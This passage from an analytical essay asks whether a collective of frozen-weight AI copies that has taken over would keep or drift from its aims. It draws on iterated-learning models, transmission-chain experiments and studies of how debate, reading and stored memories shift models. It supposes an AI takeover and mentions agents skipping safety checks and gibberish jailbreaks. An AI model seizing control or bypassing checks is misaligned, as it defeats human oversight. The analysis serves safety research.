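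In the long run, the probability x of holding A stays the same from one copy to the next, so x = 0.852x + 0.222(1 − x). This gives x = 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.148) = 0.6, which is the prior. A different error rate changes the figures in all four steps, but x is still 0.6.

The error rate does affect how quickly the starting point loses influence. In each generation, the difference between a chain that began with A and one that began with B shrinks to 0.852 − 0.222 = 0.63 of its previous size, so it halves in about 1.5 generations. If e is 0.01, the factor is 0.959 and halving takes about 16 generations.

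The starting point's influence fades much more slowly when each copy passes on more evidence. With an error rate of 0.1 and three independent notes per copy, that influence halves in about 6 generations. With twenty notes, it takes about 74,000 generations. If each copy worked for one day, that would be about 200 years, which is a long time for a human institution but a small part of the ten thousand years in the takeover scenario.

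Values keep changing even after the chain reaches the prior. With one note and an error rate of 0.1, about 15% of A-holders have a successor who adopts B, however long the chain has been running. The prior predicts how often the chain will hold A over a long period, but not which value it will hold on a particular date.

The result is different if learners always pick the most likely conclusion. When e is 0.1, a note for B reduces the probability of A to 14%, so learners adopt whichever value the note supports. Since errors are equally common in both directions, they end up with each value half the time. When e is 0.45, a note for B is such weak evidence that A still has a probability of 0.27 / 0.49 = 55%. Every copy after the first then adopts A, whatever it reads.

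| | e = 0.01 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samplers, long-run share of A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Maximisers, long-run share of A | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Generations for the start's influence to halve (samplers) | 16 | 1.5 | Less than 1 |

For maximisers, the preference for A disappears when the error rate e is below 0.4 and takes over completely when e is above 0.4. The threshold is always 1 minus the prior, so a strong prior of 0.89 would have no effect at an error rate of 0.1, while a prior of 0.51 would completely determine the outcome at an error rate of 0.495.

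### How a weak bias can produce a universal

In 2007 Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths applied this idea to grammar. Their simulated learners picked the most likely language after hearing some examples, and slightly preferred languages with regular rules to those full of exceptions. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reports that the languages became far more regular than this preference alone would suggest. The strength of the preference made no difference, as long as there was one. The result depended instead on how many examples each learner heard, with fewer examples leading to more regular languages. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, likewise found that passing a language down the generations can accentuate a very small bias.

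Bill Thompson, Kirby and Kenny Smith asked in 2016 how this would affect the learners' evolution. In the simplest version of their model, there are two types of language, and genes determine how strongly each learner favours one of them. Learners whose language matches that of their contemporaries have more offspring. The researchers started one population with no preference and another with an absolute one. In both populations, nearly everyone ended up speaking the same type of language, with only a very weak innate bias towards it. When the researchers removed cultural transmission, so that genes alone determined each learner's language, strong innate constraints evolved.

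Cultural transmission makes a weak bias as effective as a strong one. A learner with a stronger bias then has no advantage, so random mutations gradually weaken the bias. Culbertson and Kirby (2016) even suggest, in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, that the strength of an innate constraint may be unrelated to how strongly its effects appear across languages.

The same may be true of widely shared human values, such as loyalty. But the model applies best to conventions, where the benefit comes from doing what others do. Caring for one's children helps them survive even if the neighbours neglect theirs, so natural selection could well have made the bias toward it strong. The amplification also depends on how learners choose, since in a chain of samplers the result directly reflects the strength of the bias.

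### Chains of people

Experiments with people have mostly supported the prediction that a chain's starting point eventually stops affecting its outcome. In one, participants learned from examples how one quantity depended on another, and their answers became the next participant's examples. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the answers converged on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first participant had seen.

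*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) compares colour naming in an experiment with colour naming in real cultures. The experiment placed 390 people in 30 chains of 13. Each person saw a few colours labelled with between two and six invented words, then used those words to label 330 colours. The next person saw a random selection of these labels. Some chains started from a division by hue or lightness, but most started from completely random labels. Over the generations, the labelling systems came to resemble those that the World Color Survey had recorded among speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies.

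The experimenters decided who learned from whom, so no system could spread because people preferred its speakers, and the participants never had to use the words to communicate. The convergence therefore came from how people see and learn colours. This is good evidence that such biases are enough to produce a universal, though communication may still play a role in real languages. The participants came from the Berkeley community and knew English colour terms. Xu and colleagues used invented words and at most six categories to reduce the influence of English, but it could still be part of these learners' prior.

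Learning biases don't necessarily produce useful culture. Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Smith taught people random names for 27 moving objects, each with a different combination of colour, shape and movement, then taught the names those people produced to the next learners, in chains of ten people. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) reports that languages in such chains lose words until several different things have the same name, and often end up expressing no distinctions at all, which makes them very easy to learn but useless for communication.

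### Chains of language models

Experimenters can run the same kind of chain with a language model whose weights never change. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and gave it to the model as the next man's age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of several subjects, including the running times of films and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. They estimated that the chains stopped depending on their starting points after 1 to 11 steps, and the final answers looked similar to those from human chains.

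They also showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how often the coin would come up heads. Most chains ended with a coin that landed almost always on heads or almost always on tails, even though the prior has only a weak effect on any single estimate of this kind. GPT-4 need not have preferred lopsided coins for this to happen, so the result is not clear evidence that a small bias had a large effect. A learner that repeated the proportion it had seen would produce the same result, because once all ten flips came up heads, it would report 100% and tails could never appear again.

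It is unclear whether language models really have priors. Zhu and Griffiths tested the priors they had recovered by using them to predict GPT-4's judgements about whether one thing causes another. The predictions correlated with the model's answers at 0.86, but a prior that treated every possibility as equally likely did almost as well, at 0.85. For judgements about whether one thing prevents another, the figures were 0.79 and 0.72.

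Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoided the assumption by measuring only what happened to the text, and looked for attractors of the kind Sperber described. They ran 20 human texts through 50-step chains, using six models. Each model had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then checked how well the properties of the original text predicted those of the final one. If they don't predict them at all, the original text has had no lasting effect on those properties.

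The pull was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) than for length. Further training could change the pull's strength and direction. The effect of instructions is especially relevant to an AI collective, because "decide what matters and write it down for your successors" is much more open-ended than "rephrase this". But rudeness is very different from an aim, and these chains don't show that a model's priorities would move in the same way.

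Pictures make it easier to see how far a chain can drift. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, and repeated this 100 times. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents as war approached. Without any instruction to change the subject, it moved to people reading in a library, then to the library itself, and finally to a luxurious red room.

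The 700 chains started from deliberately varied descriptions and ended in about a dozen kinds of picture, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and night-time streets. The exact number depends partly on the clustering method, which puts every picture into some group, and analysing each randomness setting separately gave between 14 and 20 groups. The convergence is hard to dispute, because it appeared at all seven settings and, in further runs, with other pairs of models. But a caption leaves out most of a picture, so each model had to fill in a great deal from its training. If a collective passed on detailed records, its copies would have much less to fill in.

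### When the pull weakens

A later copy can escape the accumulation of errors if it can read the original record. Suppose a B-holder writes three notes that all support B, with an error rate of 0.1. A sampler who reads them adopts B 99.8% of the time, whether it is the first reader or the thousandth. In a chain where each copy reads only its predecessor's notes, the figure would fall towards 40%. Monica Tamariz and Kirby similarly found that drawings became simpler down the chain when people reproduced them from memory, but stayed as complex as the original when people could look at the previous drawing while they copied it. The monastic reformers who restored strict observance could likewise go back to the written rule.

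AI agents often pass on summaries instead. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested agents in 56 small simulated worlds, each with hidden rules they had to work out by trial and error. A single agent that played one world eight times and remembered everything did better than a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For most of the six models tested, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt.

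Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. On the ten worlds where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, its chains averaged 1.65 out of 5 over the later attempts. They averaged 3.47 when each writer could consult the full record of earlier attempts before writing a note of the same length, and 4.29 when the next player received the record itself. The single agent averaged 4.24, so starting a new agent did not itself lower scores.

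The agents in Liu's chains also got fresh evidence from the world, which the simplest iterated learning models leave out. Each agent could test its note by playing, and the chains kept improving on average. Across all the worlds, 89% of the facts that GPT-6.1 Sol had right in one note were right in the next, and 14% of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. By the same arithmetic as for A and B, the share of correct facts should level off at about 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56%. It levelled off at 50%, probably in part because some of the facts that appeared were wrong.

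Now suppose that A and B are rival beliefs about the world, and B is true. Each copy reads one note and makes one observation of its own, both with an error rate of 0.1, and weighs them equally. The long-run share of A falls from 60% to 24%, although every copy still has a prior of 0.6 for it. Such evidence should keep a collective's engineering sound. It is less clear what observation would correct a copy that had stopped caring about its predecessors' goal, so the prior may influence basic aims more than it influences factual beliefs.

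Selection can also overcome a learning bias. If copies in a large population are twice as likely to learn from a B-holder as from an A-holder, the share of A settles at 36% when the error rate is 0.1 and at only 5% when it is 0.01, because selection has more effect when copying is accurate. Selection can also act on the material itself. In a second version of the experiment with moving shapes, Kirby, Cornish and Smith removed ambiguous names before passing the language on. The languages then developed separate parts for separate features, such as colour and shape, instead of losing their distinctions. When Guo and colleagues retrained models on the models' own output, selecting text for quality preserved similar structure, but discarding text at random did not.

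When each learner has several teachers, the population's starting point can have a permanent effect. Suppose each copy reads three notes by different members of a large population, with an error rate of 0.05, but treats them all as evidence about a single shared value. The share of the population holding A then falls to 3% if it starts below about 45%, and rises to 98% if it starts above that. Two groups with identical learners and the same prior could therefore stay almost completely opposed, because each newcomer mostly reads notes from members who already agree with one another.

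### Where the pull would lead

A collective with frozen weights could seem almost free of limits for a long time and still end up where its prior leads. In the two-value case with samplers and an error rate of 0.01, a B-holder's successor also holds B about 97.5% of the time. After ten generations, 79% of chains that started with B would hold it, and an observer might conclude that the weights place no real limit on values. After a hundred generations, only 41% would hold B, almost exactly the share the prior predicts. We could misread the human record in the same way if we have seen too few generations of some values.

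The frozen weights may pull the collective away from the aims it had when it took over. Those aims came from both the weights and what the copies were reading at the time, such as their instructions and one another's plans. Suppose the weights alone make A more likely, but notes circulated before the takeover led nearly every copy to hold B. A chain of samplers that relied only on its predecessors' notes would gradually lose B because of the frozen weights. If the weights alone gave B a probability of 99.9%, the same process would restore B after almost any disturbance.

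We could therefore better predict the collective's aims if we knew what its copies tend to value when their context tells them little, and how accurately they pass on other values. Their default values could be better or worse for people than the aims behind the takeover. Training may have unintentionally made some aims easy to adopt and pass on, much as the image models kept returning to lighthouses.

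## Whether weights correspond to a genome

Step 4 of the argument gives an AI model's weights the role that the genome has in human societies. That role could instead belong to the training code, including the architecture (the layout of the network before it has learned anything), or to the reward signal (the scores that training uses to make some outputs more likely and others less). The choice matters because the human record shows only how loosely a genome limits values. If the genome's counterpart is the training code, the record may have little bearing on a network that has finished training.

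| Candidate | How it resembles a genome | How it differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | They stay fixed while behaviour varies, and every new copy starts with them | They already contain languages, facts and values learned from people |
| Training code and architecture | They are compact, and affect how a network learns more than what it learns | The code has no further effect once training ends |
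| Reward signal | It encourages some behaviour, as inborn pleasure and pain do | It stops when training ends, whereas people feel pleasure and pain all their lives |

### Weights as a genotype

Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* grow a protective helmet and tail spine when they detect chemicals from predators. Genetically identical fleas in safe water grow neither. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) describes the same arrangement in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The weights stay fixed, as a flea's genes do, and the output depends on the prompt.

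Ku and colleagues tested whether the comparison between weights and a genome predicts anything. Evolutionary theory holds that organisms stay flexible if their surroundings vary and give reliable cues, but that a trait tends to become fixed in the genes if the surroundings stay the same for many generations. The researchers trained small transformers to predict a point on a wave from ten examples, or to label a handwritten character from two. They varied how much the correct answers changed during training and how accurate the examples in the prompt were. Then they gave each network a prompt that contradicted its recent training and checked whether its answer followed the prompt or the training.

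The networks mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They relied on their weights when the correct answers had stayed the same during training, and on the prompt when the answers had kept changing and the prompt was reliable. In the character task, however, networks with perfectly reliable prompts kept using them even when the answers never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that staying flexible may put a network at almost no disadvantage, or that the fixed answers may have been too hard to learn.

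The networks were tiny, and their tasks had nothing to do with values. But if aims work the same way, a collective's aims would be easy to change where its training varied them and hard to change where it didn't. A model trained on thousands of different instructions would take its tasks from context, but it might keep a rule that every stage of training had rewarded. A genotype also limits what the environment can change, since chemicals in the water can make a water flea grow a helmet but not wings. Comparing weights to a genotype therefore doesn't by itself favour drift.

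### The genome as training code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) prefers a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code for training a network, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained network.

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives a reason to think that genes can't contain much more than such code does. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. Before training starts, they can't write code that finds the network's concept of a tree and rewards the network for thinking there are more trees, because they don't know where in the network the concept will form. Turner argues that the genome has the same limitation. Each person learns the concept of death, and it probably involves different brain cells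 in different people, so no gene can wire those particular cells to produce fear.

Genes can specify more of the brain's response to simple sights and sounds, because nerves from the eye and ear reach predictable places in the brain. For example, genes could build a circuit that makes cute faces rewarding. Turner infers that genes supply the learning rules, the reward system and various settings, and that adult values develop from these through experience.

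Westermarck's theory of incest avoidance fits this well. The aversion, if it exists, responds to a simple cue, growing up together, rather than to the concept of a sibling. That would explain why it also seems to affect unrelated children raised together in kibbutzim.

A later reviewer of Turner's post objected that genes could influence learned concepts indirectly, because the brain's older circuits evolved before the cortex and the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals. The reviewer's example was that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner asked for evidence that this extends to abstract concepts. The example provides little, since a person could learn to connect weapons with fear in the same way they learn what a weapon is.

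Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, applies the mapping to values and argues that evolution could only affect human values by changing how people learn and what they find rewarding, whereas training adjusts a network directly, much as experience adjusts a brain. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that people who grow up in different environments are different "training runs", rather than one trained system moved between settings.

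This is a serious problem for step 4. A Turkana herder and an Irish voter would be like two networks trained with the same code on different data. We would expect such networks to have different values, but that doesn't show that either would change its values if it read different notes.

Psychologists who compare people with networks also tend to match the weights with something a person has learned. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same kind of rule-learning task, and treated what a network stores in its weights as the counterpart of a person's memory of past examples. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) matched learning in the weights with slow trial and error within a person's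 life, and learning in context with quickly working out a rule.

The genome is best compared to the training code and the reward signal together, rather than to the code alone. Pope thinks that current models get their values much more from their training data than from their architecture, which seems "values neutral". The human genome isn't neutral. A reader of Pope's earlier post imagined an intelligent snake that grows up among people, and Pope agreed that it would probably learn to value very different things because it would lack human reward circuitry.

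### Miller's reply from behaviour genetics

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in 2022 that Turner and Pope had treated people too much like blank slates. Twin studies find genetic influence on political, religious and moral attitudes. For some traits, that influence grows with age, whereas Miller would expect it to fade if genes only set up a few simple rewards at the start of life. Miller also thought that Turner's argument proved too much. Genes can build a spine or heart without locating a finished one, so he saw no reason why they should need to locate a finished concept.

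The comparison with the spine is weak. An embryo's cells get chemical signals about where they are, so a spine forms in a predictable place, while Turner's argument is about concepts whose place depends on what someone has learned. The point about age is stronger, but Turner and Pope's account can explain it. A child with an inborn liking for order may have to meet many people and ideas before finding politics that suit that liking. This way, genes could account for half of the variation in political attitudes without encoding any.

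Miller's view would make the human record better evidence for drift. If Turner is right, cultures could easily diverge because the genome contains so little about values, and their divergence is weak evidence about weights, which contain a great deal. But if Miller is right, cultures diverged even though people are born with a rich set of motives, which would suggest that a detailed starting point can also leave a lot of room for drift.

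### How much a genome and a network contain

A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes.

For comparison, the French company Mistral released the weights of a current large model in October 2026. The model has 1 trillion parameters, or weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At 16 bits each, a common format, they would take up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much as the genome. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that only 49 billion are active at a time, but even those would take up about 130 times as much space as the genome.

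An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If each stored just one bit, the total would be 12.5 terabytes, about six times the size of the weights. By this crude measure, the weights are much closer to an educated brain than to a genome.

However, size is a poor measure of how tightly something limits values. A short program can determine every digit of a very long output, and most of a network's capacity may store facts and vocabulary. The contents of the weights are more informative. Franzen reports that Mistral trained its model on more than 160 languages, while the human genome contains no language. The weights also have room for detailed values, which is a weak reason to expect less drift than the genome comparison suggests.

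### What newcomers bring with them

A baby born to a Turkana family but raised in Dublin would speak English and probably have roughly Irish values. A newborn has not yet acquired a culture, so each generation of a human society can start from wherever the previous one ended. A new copy of an AI model already has values from human writing and later training, even if it starts work ten thousand years after the collective took over.

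In a country populated entirely by immigrants who grew up in the same Victorian village, people could learn the local laws and customs, and some might become enthusiastic about them. But every newcomer would arrive with Victorian ideas about duty and religion, however long the country had existed.

Chains of samplers eventually return to their learners' prior. A newborn's prior is what human nature favours before any upbringing, while a copy's prior also includes the upbringing. Suppose newborns would be 60% likely to adopt value A without any cultural influence, while adults from a society that teaches A are 99% likely to hold it. In the long run, a chain of newborns would hold A 60% of the time, and a chain of those adults 99%. The fact that copies start after their upbringing, and newborns before it, is probably the best reason to think the human record overstates how far a collective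 would drift.

### Learning under a fixed endowment

A person's synapses change throughout life while the genome stays the same. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls this ability to keep learning a major advantage that people still have over AI models. Pope guesses that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would, by Pope's rough estimate, accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. A copy with frozen weights makes no such updates and can only read what earlier copies wrote.

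People often acquire values through long practice. A novice may enter a monastery for practical reasons and come to love the life over twenty years. A model copy with frozen weights can read a monk's account of those years, but it can't go through them in the same way, so such values should be harder for a collective to acquire.

A frozen network no longer receives any reward, which complicates the comparison with a genome. Hunger, pain and the pleasure of holding a baby go on affecting people whatever their culture teaches, and this may be part of why kibbutz parents wanted their children to sleep at home. Any strong preference that training left in the weights would remain, but the collective would have no separate source of pleasure and pain that could pull it back from an unusual way of life, so drift is somewhat more likely.

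### Identical copies

Identical copies of an AI lack the genetic variation found among people. In a human town, an argument for abolishing private property might persuade the one resident in a hundred who is temperamentally inclined to accept it. That resident could start a small movement and perhaps win over others later. Identical copies that read the same argument in the same context would mostly respond alike, apart from randomness in how they choose their outputs.

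A new value would therefore have more trouble gaining its first few supporters among the copies. But a record that persuaded one copy could persuade nearly all the others that read it. Sameness makes small, gradual changes less likely and sudden changes throughout the collective more likely. It isn't clear which effect would be larger over ten thousand years.

### An adult with a notebook

If weights resemble a brain that has finished learning, a frozen model resembles an educated adult who can't form new long-term memories and relies on a notebook. Byrnes similarly writes that what a person has learned, without the ability to keep learning, would be "like an amnesiac".

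Some people with amnesia have been a little like a network with frozen weights. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and for the remaining 55 years of his life Molaison could hardly form new conscious memories. He was less completely frozen than a network, because he could still improve at some physical skills with practice, although he didn't remember practising. Written notes are useful to someone with amnesia only if they trust them. The musician Clive Wearing, who lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985, filled diaries with entries announcing that he was awake for the first time, and crossed out earlier ones because he didn't believe them.

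In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. This is easier to accept for an address than for a value. If the notebook said that Otto loved opera, he could buy a ticket, but he would have to listen to the opera to find out whether the entry was true.

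In a town of such adults, everyone would have the same genes and the same upbringing in a Danish village, and no one would remember anything after the age of thirty. Each morning they would read some of the town's notebooks, and each newcomer would be another thirty-year-old with the same past.

New beliefs alone could greatly change the town's behaviour. If people read in their notebooks that a neighbouring town had poisoned the wells, they might support a war that would have appalled them at thirty.

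The notebook town's basic values would be harder to change. Suppose support for human sacrifice is measured from 0 to 100, the town starts at 20, and one morning's reading can move a reader by at most 10 points. In an ordinary society, children grow up thinking their parents' views are normal, so each generation might go 5 points further than the last. At that rate, support would rise from 20 to 80 in twelve generations. In the notebook town, every reader starts each morning at 20 and compares proposals with the village they remember rather than with last year's slightly milder practice, so support could never rise above 30.

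A book can sometimes change a person's basic values in a day, and some readers have given up meat after finishing one. The town could live by such a book for thousands of years, but its residents would have to read it and adopt its values again every morning. Values that take years of shared life to develop, such as devotion to a particular child, would probably not form.

### Weights among the layers of an agent

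The comparison with an adult treats the weights as one thing, but different stages of training produce them. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes five layers that shape an agent's behaviour:

1. Pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of data.
2. Post-training, which shapes the model's usual conduct and what it refuses to do.
3. Self-narrative, a written description of the agent's own character, which it may be able to edit.
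4. Memory.
5. Changes to the weights while the agent is in use.

In a collective with frozen weights, only the self-narrative and the memory can change. Tallam calls pretraining the layer "closest to an inherited biological endowment" and describes post-training as an initial condition that still matters but no longer fully determines where the agent ends up.

Tallam also ran a small experiment on what happens when someone tries to undo a change. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini started with a description of itself as careful. Tallam replaced this with a description of a decisive character, and let the agent store memories of users who asked for quick, confident answers. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, with higher scores for a more decisive style. The average was 2.0 at first,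 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This shows that memories can outweigh a description of the agent's character. It is weaker evidence that the agent's aims changed, because one user had asked it to remember that speed mattered more than completeness for that team. An agent that only ever wanted to help its users would also have given the team shorter answers.

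"Initial condition" is also a misleading name for post-training if the weights stay frozen. An initial condition, such as the opening move of a chess game, happens once and its influence may fade, whereas frozen weights affect every output of every copy. In the learning chains, the first learner's notes were the initial condition, and the weights were part of the prior that the whole chain kept returning to.

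### How much of step 4 survives

Weights are like a genome in that they stay the same while everything around them changes, and every new member starts with them. But people are shaped by both their genes and their upbringing, and only the genes stayed nearly fixed while cultures diverged. In a collective with frozen weights, the counterparts of both stay fixed. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive similarly places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, partly because networks start from random weights while a baby's brain already has considerable structure.

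Step 4 therefore holds only in the weaker form that a fixed, shared base can leave room for values to depend on what newcomers read. Human history can't show how much room frozen weights leave, because no human society has had members who all arrived with the same finished upbringing. If such members would resist new values as much as most educated adults do, comparing weights to a genome overstates how much values would drift, perhaps by a lot.

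There are reasons to doubt that frozen weights would limit a collective's aims. A person usually grows up in one or two cultures, while a language model learns from the writings of thousands and can write as a Shaker or as a Viking. Its training may have given it a default character without making others hard to adopt. Developers also train models to follow a great variety of instructions, whereas children are not raised to take their purpose in life from whatever they read. Ku and colleagues found that small networks relied on the prompt when their training was varied in this way.

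Copies can also read far more than the people in the notebook town can. Amodei says that models adapt very well within a context of a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads). That is roughly 750,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*. Before a copy did any work, a text of that length could lead it through hundreds of small steps, each starting where the last one ended. The limit of 10 points in a morning would then be far too low. If a single reading could move a copy by 60 points, the collective could stay at 80 indefinitely with its weights still at 20, as long as its copies kept reading the same text.

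## How memory and interaction change models with frozen weights

Step 5 of the argument depends on how much reading can change a model whose weights stay fixed, which researchers can measure. Since late 2025 they have tested single agents that argue, read or consult stored memories, and studied societies of up to 148,000 agents.

### How a stored belief can redirect an aim

A model with the same weights can make opposite decisions depending on what it has read. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* applies this to beliefs that an agent works out for itself and then saves. For example, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it stores that conclusion, it will apply the same trained values to a much larger group in later sessions. It would then see deleting a thousand idle agents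 as mass killing rather than routine maintenance. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

The agent's basic value is still avoiding harm to people, and only the rules it derives from that value have changed. A misaligned collective could change in the same way if its aim depended on a loosely defined word. Copies devoted to "the company" at takeover might conclude a century later that the company is really its archive.

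Herd thinks developers would struggle to prevent this, because the beliefs that redirect an agent are hard to separate from those that make it better at its work. The evidence in April 2025 was anecdotal. Some chatbots had claimed to be self-aware, and long conversations between models had reportedly ended in plans for a revolution. Herd's definition of memory also includes fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. Only the part of the argument about stored text therefore applies to a collective with frozen weights.

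### What a text can make a fixed network do

Context could affect a model, but only within narrow limits. Mathematicians have studied whether there are behaviours that no text in the context can produce.

In a transformer, each layer updates its representation of a word by averaging information from the words before it. It gives each of those words a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the layer's output for some word is t, and someone puts a new item in front of the text. If the new item takes a share a of the attention and contributes information v, the output becomes

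t′ = a v + (1 − a) t

because all the other shares shrink by the same factor, 1 − a. The new item can add something and turn down everything else. It can't make the layer attend more to the third word than to the fifth if the layer did the opposite before.

Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi described this limit in 2023. They worked with prefixes, which are lists of numbers that a program tunes and feeds into a model ahead of the text. They trained a tiny transformer to sort numbers into ascending order and found no prefix that made it sort them into descending order, though retraining the weights did. If the network had learned both tasks in training, a prefix could determine which one it performed. The limit is strict only for a single layer. In a deep network, a prefix alters one layer's output, which can change what later layers attend to.

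In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed, for a given single transformer layer, sets of examples that no prompt of any length could make it reproduce. They also proved that there is a sufficiently powerful transformer that, with the right prompt, can approximate any function from one sequence to another, as long as small changes in the function's input never cause disproportionately large changes in its output. In 2024, Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed that much smaller transformers can also do this.

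These results are compatible because the universality proofs are about weights that a mathematician chooses, much as an engineer can design a computer to run any program. A language model gets its weights from training, and nobody has proved that training produces a machine that general. The prompts in the proofs can also be arbitrary lists of numbers, whereas a copy's notes consist of words.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a network trained on many tasks as a Bayesian learner whose prior is the mix of tasks it met in training. A prompt is evidence about which task the network faces, and some targets can't be reached without changing the weights. Suppose training leaves a model with a prior of one in a million for value B, and each note it reads is twice as likely if B is right as if it is wrong. After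 20 notes the odds are about even, and after 30 the model gives B a probability of 99.9%. If the prior were exactly zero, no number of notes would help. A model that has learned from the writings of thousands of cultures probably gives few human values a prior of zero, so it could probably come to favor a wide range of values with its weights frozen.

But we can't predict where a collective would go just from the wide range of places it could go. Somebody has to write the thirty notes, and copies that give B a one-in-a-million chance will rarely write them. Attackers can break a model's trained refusals with strings of gibberish found by a search program, but a copy is unlikely to write such a string in an honest summary of its day's work. Whether ordinary text shifts models' behavior is a question about bias, which the proofs don't address.

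### Arguments and books

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task, and then asked again. In one task, two models from different companies debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a risky request. After ten rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 had changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases. This rose to as much as 72.7% when the other model used a specific persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 changed its view in 24.9% of the debates.

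The researchers also tested conduct by asking a model which action it would take or having it choose between software tools that implied different views. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of debates and Claude's in 40.0%. Claude's conduct changed more than its stated views. In longer tests of persuasion, stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while conduct kept changing as the conversation continued.

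Reading had less effect. The researchers gave models up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, then asked them about subjects such as gun control. xAI's Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own research on the same figures, it changed only 1.7% of its answers. The research agents mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, which may be why they changed fewer answers. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently weaken the effect of reading, so the models may have responded more to a text's general outlook than to its arguments.

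The 54.7% comes from questions that were unusually open to change. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and moral dilemmas on which models often disagree. The debates and the reading also used different questions, so the gap between 54.7% and 1.7% is only a rough measure of how much stronger debate is than reading. The researchers tested the models immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the new views would have lasted.

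In these debates, the pressure came from a model with different weights and often a different opinion. A collective made up of copies of one model would also lack such an opponent. Copies that start with the same opinion have less reason to argue one another out of it, unless their work or records give some of them a different view.

### Stored memories and tool use

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is about what agents do when they remember irrelevant facts about a user. In one example, an agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels. It later has to merge a large product catalogue and must choose between a quick check and a comprehensive one. Although the user's reading habits have nothing to do with the catalogue, remembering them makes the agent more likely to choose the quick check.

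The researchers built 105 such scenarios in fields including medicine, finance and law. In each they identified the settings that mattered for safety, performance or legal compliance, and measured

r = settings that changed for the worse / settings that mattered

relative to the same agent with no memories. With neutral memories about the user, r averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 across eight models. With memories of a user who was impatient, thrifty, fond of simplicity, relaxed about risk or averse to supervision, it was between 0.38 and 0.83.

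These figures describe a worst case. The researchers had an AI system write the memories and revise them, over up to four attempts, to cause as much drift as possible in one model, GPT-5.2. Some memories used the same words as the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%.

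The experiment is still good evidence that a record can work as an instruction when nobody meant it as one. In Llama 3.3, an open model, the biased memories pushed the network's internal activity in the same direction as explicit orders to behave that way. Common memory software made this more likely by dropping the setting of a story and storing only a general preference. A collective's records could have a similar effect. If copies once skipped safety checks during an emergency, a shortened account that left out the emergency might lead later copies to skip them on an ordinary day.

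It is less clear that any aim changed. Like the agent in Tallam's experiment, these agents may only have been trying to please their users.

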